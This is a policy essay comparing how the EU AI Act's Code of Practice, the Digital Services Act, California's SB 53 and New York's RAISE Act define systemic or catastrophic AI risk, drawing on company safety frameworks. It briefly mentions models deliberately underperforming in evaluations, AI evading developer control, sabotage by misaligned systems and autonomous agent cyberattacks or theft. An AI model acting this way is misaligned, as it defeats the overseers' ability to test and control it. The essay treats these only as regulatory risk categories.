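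The drafters' reason would also exclude biological weapons, which other laws forbid too, yet nobody suggested leaving those off the list. It is more useful to ask whether another law requires the model's developer to test for the harm. According to CDT, none of the four laws reliably does this for discrimination. The drafters also had not asked about other laws when they published their criteria three months earlier.

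CDT was less convincing when it called the draft an outlier internationally. It pointed out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* covers privacy and environmental risks, and Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues added that Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, had edited that report. But a scientific survey can easily include every risk that researchers take seriously, whereas each compulsory risk in the Code commits every signatory to months of work.

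### Child abuse material and intimate images

The third draft drew protests. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, told the AI Office that the requirements had moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Some of the Act's negotiators also wrote to the Commission. Civil society groups sent Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), objecting to the "downgrading" of fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures.

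"Downgrading" is a more accurate word for the change to discrimination than for the change to the images, which had never been on the compulsory list. Still, the groups had lost a promise to consider these risks, and considering them was now optional.

They also had a better case here than on discrimination, because sometimes only the developer can find the problem. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues cite LAION-5B, a dataset found to contain child abuse material. Outside researchers could discover this only because the dataset was open. Most developers keep their training data private, so nobody else can search it. Other laws can punish people who make or share such images, but they don't give outsiders access to the data.

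### Two routes in the final text

The final Code of July 2025 kept the four compulsory risks and replaced the optional list with a procedure that every signatory must follow. Under Measure 2.1, the four specified risks automatically count as systemic, and the developer must look for any others and decide whether they are systemic too.

The wording of the four risks also changed. Loss of control now includes models that create or improve other AI systems on their own, which restores part of the first draft's entry on automated research. Harmful manipulation can include "exploitation based on protected characteristics", such as ethnicity or religion, which is the closest the compulsory list comes to covering discrimination.

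The second route has three steps. Suppose a developer notices that some lonely users talk to its chatbot for hours every day and seem to become more distressed.

1. **Compile a list.** The developer lists risks that could be systemic, based on five types, which concern fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security and society at large. It must draw on examples in Appendix 1.1 of the Code, which include public mental health, non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child abuse material. It must also take into account its own monitoring, past incidents and relevant information from the AI Office. This developer could hardly leave mental health off its list.

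2. **Analyse each risk.** Appendix 1.2 repeats three conditions from the Act's definition as essential characteristics: specificity to high-impact capabilities, impact on the EU market and spread along the value chain. Six contributing characteristics also inform the decision. The developer asks whether the risk grows with the model's capabilities or reach, whether it develops quickly, whether it triggers other harms, whether it is hard to reverse, and whether a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage. It also looks at the sources of the risk, using Appendix 1.3.

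3. **Decide.** The developer identifies the risks that it considers systemic.

In this example, the harm grows with reach, and it can spread through companion apps that other companies build on the model. It may also grow with capability, if models that are better at conversation keep people talking for longer. But older chatbots kept lonely people talking too, so the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's text doesn't define "specific" any further than the Act does. It also doesn't say how many contributing characteristics a risk should have, or how much weight to give each one.

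The drafters changed the criteria as well as the list. They kept the second draft's considerations about the nature of the harm, nearly word for word, as contributing characteristics. They dropped two of the practical considerations: whether a developer can assess the risk and whether anyone has shown how to test for it. International recognition remains only as something the drafters took into account when choosing the four specified risks. These considerations were the strongest reasons for including discrimination, so a developer applying the final criteria has less reason to include it than the drafters had in December 2024, although reach, which also supports including it, remains in the criteria.

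### Discrimination as a source of risk

Appendix 1.3 lists discriminatory bias and "disregard for fundamental rights" among the propensities that can give rise to systemic risk. The capabilities it lists include any that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". However, the specified risks don't include discrimination or the infringement of rights in general.

A source is a factor that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or together with other factors. The list of sources shows a developer where to look, and the developer can find bias there without concluding that it amounts to a systemic risk. But the developer must analyse a specified risk, such as cyber offence, even if it expects to find very little.

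### What follows once a developer identifies a risk

Identifying a risk commits the developer to a lot of work. Besides writing scenarios, the developer must also gather evidence from sources such as research papers, incident databases and interviews. In the chatbot example, it might interview users and psychiatrists.

Providers must then evaluate the model using methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The results must be valid and reproducible. Testers must push the model as hard as likely attackers would, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

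The developer then uses its tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For risks beyond the four, it may use other suitable criteria instead. The final Code is stricter than the third draft in requiring criteria for every risk the developer identifies.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One applies when the developer searches early but can't find anyone qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

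The other applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other things, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code came out, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A new chatbot might therefore need no outside tests of its effect on mental health because it resembles one from 2024, even if nobody measured the older one's effect.

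Outside evaluators test for the risks that the developer has identified. CDT criticised the third draft for not requiring evaluators to check whether the developer had missed any risks, and the final text doesn't require this either.

The developer records all this in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must include the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and describe how the developer searched for risks beyond the four. The Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim report straight away.

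These duties create more work for a company that adds a fifth risk. A company that doesn't add one must still describe its search, but it avoids the other duties. CDT had warned that the third draft "actively dissuades" developers from assessing risks to rights. The final procedure is an improvement because it requires a real search, but companies still have an incentive to find no additional risks.

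### Incidents that infringe fundamental rights

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office, including infringements of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, whether or not they have called the risk systemic. If a model's involvement led to such an infringement, even indirectly, the developer must send an initial report within 15 days of becoming aware that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten for deaths.

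Suppose a court finds that a recruitment tool illegally rejected older applicants because of the language model inside it. The model's developer would have to report the incident within 15 days of learning of the model's role, even if it had never listed discrimination as a risk. It would also have to consider the incident when it next compiled its list, and to update its Model Report if the incident seriously undermined the case that the model's risks are acceptable.

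This allows harms to rights to re-enter the procedure, but only after someone has suffered them and the developer has found out. Signatories must look for incidents in sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases. Biased decisions are less likely to appear there than power cuts or deaths.

### Signatories and enforcement

*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* reports that by 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code and Meta had refused. A company that refuses must still meet the Act's duties, but it isn't bound by the Code's list and can propose its own way of complying. For companies that sign, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act.

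The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026, and the AI Office could use formal requests for information to learn how companies have used their discretion over the list. Signatories must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and be able to show them to the Office. Officials can ask a developer why it left out privacy or discrimination after considering it.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A company could therefore add a fifth risk, or consider others and reject them, without anyone outside the company and the AI Office knowing.

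The list can change. The third draft's preamble said that the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would regularly review the Code, and that the Office could encourage updates to cover emerging systemic risks. But each signatory would have to sign such an update, so a company that objected to a longer list could keep to the old one.

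## Systemic risk in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, applies its systemic risk rules to services based on how many people use them. Its list of systemic risks explicitly covers elections and discrimination.

Under Article 33, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". Neither criterion depends on how advanced the technology is. The designated services include TikTok, Google Search, Wikipedia and the clothes shop Zalando.

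Article 34 requires the company behind such a service to assess four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

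Article 35 then requires measures to reduce the risks, and Article 40 gives outside researchers access to data. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40 to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. The AI Act gives researchers no comparable right.

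The DSA lists systemic risks but never defines the term. Hacker and colleagues review critics who argue that this open-ended list leaves the term's meaning to political pressure and bargaining with platforms. For example, the list includes elections, so a platform can't dispute that they are covered, but it can dispute how serious a risk to them is. The DSA's recitals contain little detail on elections because member states disagree about how much responsibility platforms should bear for political speech. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) fill some of that gap with advice on reducing risks to elections.

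### Five differences from the AI Act

| | AI Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | A model's high-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision that its capabilities or impact are equivalent | 45 million monthly EU users and designation by the Commission |
| Whether the law lists the risks | No, it defines them; the Code of Practice lists four compulsory ones | Yes, in four groups |
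| Whether advanced capability matters | Yes, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities | No |
| How harm spreads | From a model into the products that companies build on it | Among the users of a service |
| Who audits | No yearly audit; outside evaluators usually test the model under the Code, and the Commission can evaluate it too | Independent auditors, every year |

Hacker and colleagues call the spread of harm under the AI Act "vertical" and under the DSA "horizontal". Suppose, for example, that LinkedIn, a designated platform, used a language model to rank applicants for recruiters, and the model marked women down. LinkedIn would have to assess the problem under the DSA, and nobody would need to show that advanced models are more biased than old ones. If a small software company sold the same ranking tool to the same recruiters, the DSA's rules on systemic risk wouldn't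 apply to it.

The companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*), which is an obvious weakness. But a DSA auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, so it can object if the company has skipped a listed risk. The evaluators who test models under the Code are not tasked with checking compliance.

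### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to come under the DSA's strictest rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*.

Vermeulen and Lemoine estimate that 159.1 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search function each month, about three and a half times the threshold. The number has grown quickly, from 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025 (Lorente and Gardhouse, *Between search and platform*, 2026) to 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026 (OpenAI, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*). None of these figures includes people who use ChatGPT without its search function.

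The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The Commission decided that ChatGPT meets this definition as a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI did not contest this. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) finds the decision defensible because the definition doesn't prescribe a format, and he expects the same decision for other chatbots once they have enough users. He also warns that some of the rules will fit chatbots badly, because legislators wrote them for services that pass on other people's content, while chatbots also produce their own.

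OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, it must assess and reduce the risks from its service and algorithms by then. It must also undergo yearly audits, give vetted researchers access to data, set up an independent compliance function and publish a register of advertisements. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue, twice the maximum for general-purpose models under the AI Act.

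The register matters because OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT across 31 markets a week before the designation. Advertisers supply hints about which conversations are relevant to their products. Olaizola Rosenblat wants OpenAI to publish these hints, which would show whether a company can ask to have its ads shown to someone describing symptoms of an illness.

The DSA could also affect when OpenAI releases new models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a company to assess risks every year and before it introduces any function likely to have a critical impact on them. Before the designation, MLex raised the possibility that these duties would slow updates to the models in ChatGPT. A new model could well count as such a function, but the DSA sets no level of risk at which the company must hold it back.

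### Whether the chat function is covered

The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, takes this example from Politico, which concluded that ChatGPT's designation as a search engine leaves most conversations uncovered.

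Marco Bassini of Tilburg University, however, leaves open whether the duties extend to the whole service. In *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore, he observes that the Commission counted only search users but designated "ChatGPT" without qualification. When Mast commented two days after the designation, the Commission had published only a short press release, not the decision itself.

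Lorente and Gardhouse make the boldest argument for full coverage. They claim that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it is offline, because the model was trained on much of the web and meets the same need for information. This stretches the definition too far, because a model that answers only from its training doesn't search any websites. The AI Act's Recital 119, which they cite in support, describes a chatbot that "performs searches of, in principle, all websites".

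Vermeulen and Lemoine make a better argument, which is that Article 34 covers risks from a service and its "related systems", and the chat function could be a system related to search. They also compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging. This comparison supports their argument less, because it suggests that part of a popular app can fall outside the designation.

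The argument from related systems works well for elections. ChatGPT switches to web search automatically, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. When a voter looks up the candidates and then discusses them in the same conversation, the later answers build on the search results, so it would be strange to assess only the search. The argument works less well for a lonely user who talks to the chatbot for hours about their life, because that conversation may never involve a search, even though Article 34 mentions mental well-being.

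### What OpenAI must assess under each law

Under the AI Act, OpenAI has to assess the model. Because it committed to the Code of Practice, it must examine the four specified risks, including harmful manipulation, but it may conclude that the model poses no systemic risk to non-discrimination or democratic processes. The assessment covers the model wherever OpenAI sells it, including to businesses that build their own products on it.

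Under the DSA, OpenAI has to assess ChatGPT as people in the EU use it. The assessment must cover discrimination and elections, as well as matters that a test of the model alone would miss, such as the advertising system. Vermeulen and Lemoine add how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources, because media pluralism is one of the rights in Article 34.

Political advice falls under both laws. For the AI Act, OpenAI might run an experiment to test whether the model can shift people's votes when instructed to. For the DSA, it would need to know what ChatGPT tells Europeans who ask about an election, and whether the answers favour one party. Mast hopes the laws will complement each other in this way, with the AI Act addressing the model and the DSA addressing the service in use.

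### Recital 118 and the overlap

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118* states that when a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, the DSA's rules on managing risk apply to it. The AI Act's corresponding obligations "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover "emerge and are identified in such models".

The word "corresponding" suggests that the presumption replaces only those AI Act duties that the DSA also imposes. On this reading, a company would still have to red-team its model, because the AI Act requires that and the DSA doesn't. The drafters can't have meant the presumption to apply as broadly as its literal wording might allow. The DSA covers public security, which an attack with a biological weapon plainly threatens, so a company could then argue that it no longer needs to test its chatbot for help with weapons.

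The exception is also circular, because it applies only if someone identifies a risk in the model, and a developer that relies on the presumption has less reason to look for one. Since the presumption is in a recital, it can't cancel the duties in Article 55.

The presumption applies only "to the extent" that the model is part of the designated service. OpenAI couldn't use ChatGPT's DSA assessment to show that it had met its duties for a model it also sells to banks and newspapers.

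### An example: the wrong voting deadline

Suppose a country moves its deadline for postal votes from Friday to Wednesday. A social network with 60 million EU users has a built-in assistant that replies publicly to questions, as Grok does on X. The assistant's model learned the old deadline in training. The assistant answers 100,000 questions about the deadline and gets 2,000 of them wrong.

If ten people saw each false reply, the replies would get 20,000 views. But false replies might start arguments, and the network's recommendation algorithm might promote posts that people argue about. If 500 people then saw each one, they would get a million views. A test of the model would correctly measure the 2% error rate but would not detect most of the harm.

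The presumption in Recital 118 looks reasonable for the harm on the network itself. Hacker and colleagues class false information about voting procedures as a risk to elections under the DSA. The network can measure how far the replies spread, stop promoting them and add a link to the electoral authority. The AI Act would probably have added little, because an unintended error isn't harmful manipulation, and such errors are hard to call specific to advanced capabilities when newer models tend to make fewer of them.

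The presumption works less well if the network rents the model from another company, because the network can correct what appears on its own pages but usually can't retrain the model. The same model might also answer questions in a local newspaper's app, where readers would get the wrong deadline and no link.

Hacker and colleagues accept the presumption only if companies assess the model and the platform together, including risks that arise from the combination. Their main example is the large number of sexualised images that Grok produced on X. The recital does not require a joint assessment. If different companies own the model and the platform, each may assume the other has dealt with the problem.

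### Should democratic harms be left to the DSA?

There is a good case for addressing harms such as election disinformation through the DSA. The damage from a false claim about an election depends largely on how many people see it, which a platform can measure but a model's developer often can't. The DSA also avoids the dispute over whether a risk is "specific" to advanced models. Platforms repeat their assessments every year, so they can account for a new election or rumour, and researchers can check some of the results. Hacker and colleagues, who criticise both laws, think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

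The way companies have carried out their duties weakens this case, because a duty to assess risks to elections achieves less if companies submit much the same report each year. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress on civic discourse and elections in the second round of DSA reports from Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X, published in November 2025.

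The more basic objection is that the DSA applies to models only when they are part of a platform or search engine, as Hacker and colleagues note. If a developer sells a model to a political consultancy that writes tailored messages to voters, neither company has to assess systemic risks under the DSA. The same is true of a developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download and run.

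The DSA does apply if the resulting messages appear on a large platform, regardless of who wrote them or which model they used. The AI Act also helps, because it requires companies to make some AI-generated content detectable. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 120* links that duty to the platforms' work on democratic risks. But people who run a model on their own computers can try to remove the markings that make its output detectable, and messages sent by email or text may never reach a large platform.

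The Code of Practice partly fills this gap, since signatories must test a model for harmful manipulation before it reaches the consultancy or the public. The Code probably doesn't cover the wrong voting deadline in the newspaper's app, because the error isn't manipulation. The DSA's rules on systemic risk don't cover it either, because the app has too few users.

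## What counts as a catastrophic risk

The EU's two laws have gaps, but both count damage to democracy and fundamental rights among the risks of AI or platforms. By contrast, California's and New York's laws on frontier models require developers to assess only catastrophic risk, which both states define by the number of casualties and the dollar value of damage.

### California's definition

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI legislation, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

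- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combinations of a model with other software where the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Falls in share prices don't count as loss of property, so if a chatbot's false report about a bank wiped $500 billion off the stock market, none of that loss would count.

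The condition about human oversight makes the entry on cyberattacks narrow. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, humans are supervising the attack, so on a plain reading it doesn't qualify. It probably would if the gang gave the model a target and left it to work alone. The legislators named "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among their concerns and instructed courts to interpret the law liberally, so a judge might read the wording more broadly.

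The law also does not define "single incident". If an AI agent acting alone stole $1,000 from each of 1.2 million people over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, but a court would have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or 1.2 million.

The definition determines what a company has to report. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how it sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. It must also publish a summary of those assessments with each new model. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the law sets no level of risk at which the company must hold a model back.

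The definition also affects which whistleblowers SB 53 protects. The law covers safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who discovers that a model marks down women's CVs would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

Legislators settled on the figure of 50 people late. An earlier analysis by a California State Assembly committee describes a threshold of more than 100. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. It has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk.

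### New York's version

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used a different term, "critical harm", and a higher casualty threshold. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damage, according to *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature*. Repeat violations could have cost a company up to $30 million.

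Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed with the legislature on changes to align it with California's law. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

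The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) now matches California's almost word for word, including the causes and exclusions. The remaining differences concern enforcement. According to the amendment's full text, companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million.

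Congress has not enacted its own definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. California and New York would let companies report incidents under an equivalent federal standard if state officials designate one.

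New York may require companies to do more about catastrophic risk. A bill published by the New York State Senate would require regulators to set minimum standards for company frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The standards would limit a company's freedom to choose a lenient threshold but wouldn't add harms to the list.

### Counting elections and jobs

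Suppose a biased model lowers each of a million applicants' chances of getting a job by one percentage point. On average, 10,000 applicants miss out on a job as a result. If each job pays $50,000 a year and none of the 10,000 finds other work, they lose $500 million in the first year and $1.5 billion over three years. The real loss would be smaller because most of them would find other work, but it could plausibly pass $1 billion with more applicants or a larger bias.

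Unfair CV ranking still wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk in California. Wages that someone never earned are probably not property, and a million decisions by thousands of employers don't look like a single incident. Most importantly, ranking CVs unfairly isn't one of the listed causes, so it wouldn't qualify even if it cost applicants $100 billion.

There can still be a loss to count when other people get those jobs. California counts theft, even though the thief ends up with the victim's money.

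Harm to an election is harder to express in these units. Suppose ten million people vote and the leading candidate is ahead by 100,000. If false stories written by a model persuade 60,000 of that candidate's supporters to switch, the other candidate wins by 20,000. The deception has changed who governs the country by persuading only 0.6% of voters, but it has killed nobody and destroyed no property. If the new government later closed hospitals and people died as a result, persuading voters would still not be a listed cause.

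A stolen election could qualify as a catastrophic risk if an unsupervised AI agent hacked the electoral register and 60 people died in riots over the result. The cyberattack and the deaths would make it qualify. If the country accepted the false result peacefully, the attack would qualify only if it caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

| Example | Large enough | Single incident | Listed cause |
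|---|---|---|---|
| A novice makes a virus with a model's expert-level help and kills 200 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised agent steals $1,000 from each of 1.2 million people | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Hackers direct a model through an attack that does $3 billion of damage to a power grid | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| An unsupervised agent hacks an electoral register and 60 people die in riots | Yes, if it materially contributed to the deaths | Arguably | Yes |
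| A model's false stories swing an election | No | Unclear | No |
| Biased screening costs a million applicants one percentage point each | Probably not | Doubtful | No |

Defenders of this narrow definition usually argue that other laws deal with other harms. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with most state AI laws and proposals, which focus on matters such as bias and discrimination. SB 53 also leaves duties under other laws intact. This is a reasonable defence of how the definition is drafted, but the EU's experience suggests that the other laws may not require anyone to test the model itself.

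### Severity in company frameworks

Companies were listing severe harms in their own frameworks before legislators wrote such lists. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023 and that 11 other companies followed. It describes the frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. This is most plausible for SB 53, because California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made such frameworks standard practice. The short list of harms in SB 53 therefore partly reflects what the companies had already decided to assess.

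OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher bar than the state laws. It counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's figure is $1 billion. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

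In other respects, OpenAI's standard is broader than California's. It counts economic damage, not just property damage, so it could include lost wages. It also has no single-incident rule, although the harm must be immediate or irreversible. But the threshold is so high that these differences hardly help the job applicants. If a lost year of work is valued at $50,000, it would take four million lost years to reach $200 billion. If the model reduced each applicant's chance of being hired by one percentage point, it would have to screen 400 million applicants to cause that much damage.

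The framework closely tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" threshold, which requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one, which requires them during development. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave as one reason early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

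Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, gives no number for how much harm counts as catastrophic. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic expressly declines to adopt the definition in SB 53 and deals with that law in a separate document. The policy's thresholds cover help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and AI that automates research. The threshold for newly invented weapons gives some sense of scale, since it covers events at least as bad as COVID-19, which killed millions of people.

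Anthropic's wording is broad enough to include some political harms. Its list includes automated research partly because this could rapidly disrupt the global balance of power. None of the policy's thresholds for the listed areas concerns elections or discrimination. The company addresses harms outside the policy through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society.

Google DeepMind also defines its thresholds in words. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, describe them as capability levels at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of "severe harm", which they don't quantify in deaths or dollars. The September 2025 version of the framework added harmful manipulation. In April 2026 the company introduced a lower set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, to identify less extreme risks sooner, but only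 in some of the areas it already covered.

| Law or framework | Threshold | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from AGORA | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property, from one incident | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Public information, lawful federal activity, harm to which the model didn't materially contribute, share prices |
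| RAISE Act as amended, from the New York State Senate | The same | The same | The same |
| Preparedness Framework, from OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Harms already possible in 2021, and gradual harms that people can repair |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, from Anthropic | No number; existential threats or destabilised global systems | Includes chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI and automated research | Harms left to other company policies |
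| Frontier Safety Framework, from Flynn and colleagues | "Severe harm", without a number | Includes manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models | Most lesser harms, though lower thresholds now cover some |

### One OpenAI document for two laws

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, which serves both California's law and the EU Code of Practice. Combining the two is awkward because California requires an assessment of catastrophic risk, while the EU requires one of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights. If OpenAI had applied California's numerical thresholds in Europe, it would have replaced the EU's definition with a much narrower one.

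OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says systemic risk "includes" foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. This wording makes the numbers an example, not a limit. In the framework's introduction, "systemic" covers both catastrophic risks under California's law and systemic risks under the AI Act.

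The list of risks confirms this reading. Its four categories are cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Manipulation includes election interference, which would not be on the list if every risk had to involve 51 deaths. The cyber offence entry also covers help for human attackers, which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

However, these are the same four risks that the Code requires companies to assess, and it also requires them to search for others, including risks to fundamental rights. OpenAI describes a broad process for finding risks, with input from outside researchers and the European Commission, but that process tests whether a model's capabilities create "a risk of severe harm". Neither the AI Act nor the Code uses that test, and under both a harm can be systemic without being severe for any one person.

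A company that looks for severe harm is unlikely to find biased screening, however many people it affects. The framework is a public summary, so OpenAI may have considered discrimination and given the AI Office its reasons for rejecting it. But the office should ask about this step if it wants to know whether California's idea of catastrophe is shaping assessments in Europe.

Companies use the size of a harm mainly to decide which risks to test for, and then use capability thresholds to decide what to do next. OpenAI's two frameworks define severe harm very differently, as thousands of deaths in one and just over 50 in the other. Yet the Preparedness Framework's two thresholds for biological weapons reappear almost unchanged as the upper two of the newer document's three tiers. A model reaches the lower of these two if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in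 creating a known biological or chemical threat. Testers can measure this help, but they can't measure whether an eventual attack would kill 60 people or 6,000.

### The argument for putting severe harms first

The frameworks share a line of reasoning that they rarely set out in full. It has four premises:

1. Advanced models could contribute to harms that are enormous and that nobody could reverse.
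2. People can't learn to prevent such a harm by letting it happen once, so developers must look for the danger before release.
3. Expert testers, time and management attention are limited, so testing for one harm leaves less for others.
4. Courts, regulators and updates to the model can put lesser harms right after release.

Therefore, developers should put severe, irreversible harms first when they test a model before release.

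The first premise has become easier to defend. In 2024, critics of the EU Code's first draft complained about theoretical risks of unclear likelihood. By September 2026, OpenAI had a model that could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That capability is no longer theoretical, although it doesn't make a catastrophe likely.

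The probability of a harm still matters a great deal. A disaster that would kill ten million people causes 10,000 expected deaths a year if its annual probability is one in a thousand, and 10 if it is one in a million. Nobody can currently tell those two probabilities apart for an engineered pandemic. OpenAI requires a risk to be "plausible", meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway to the harm, but it doesn't set a minimum probability. A list of risks chosen by severity can therefore include very unlikely events and leave out harms that happen every day.

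The second premise is the strongest, because a company can withdraw a faulty model from its own service but can't withdraw a virus or the instructions for making one.

The third premise is true in general but supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Laboratory trials like the one by Hong and colleagues take weeks, but a large developer could easily run paired job applications through its model. The executives who decide on a release are more likely to be short of attention than the developer is to be short of other resources, and a résumé test takes little of their attention unless its result can delay the launch.

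The fourth premise is the weakest. Biased screening often goes unnoticed, and nobody repairs a harm they haven't noticed. Some harms are hard to undo even after people discover them. For example, if voters learn in March that false stories decided a January election, the winner will probably still be in office.

Even if all four premises hold, they support giving some harms priority over others, not excluding the rest. To justify leaving discrimination out of testing altogether, a company would also have to argue that testing for it makes the tests for weapons or cyberattacks noticeably worse. None of these frameworks presents evidence for that.

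### Small harms that add up

The argument also relies on the assumption that a severe harm arrives as one large event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the paper on systemic risk with Hacker and Edwards, disputes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She calls a catastrophe decisive if it comes from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many smaller disruptions that interact and weaken a society, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse. Her examples of these disruptions include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights.

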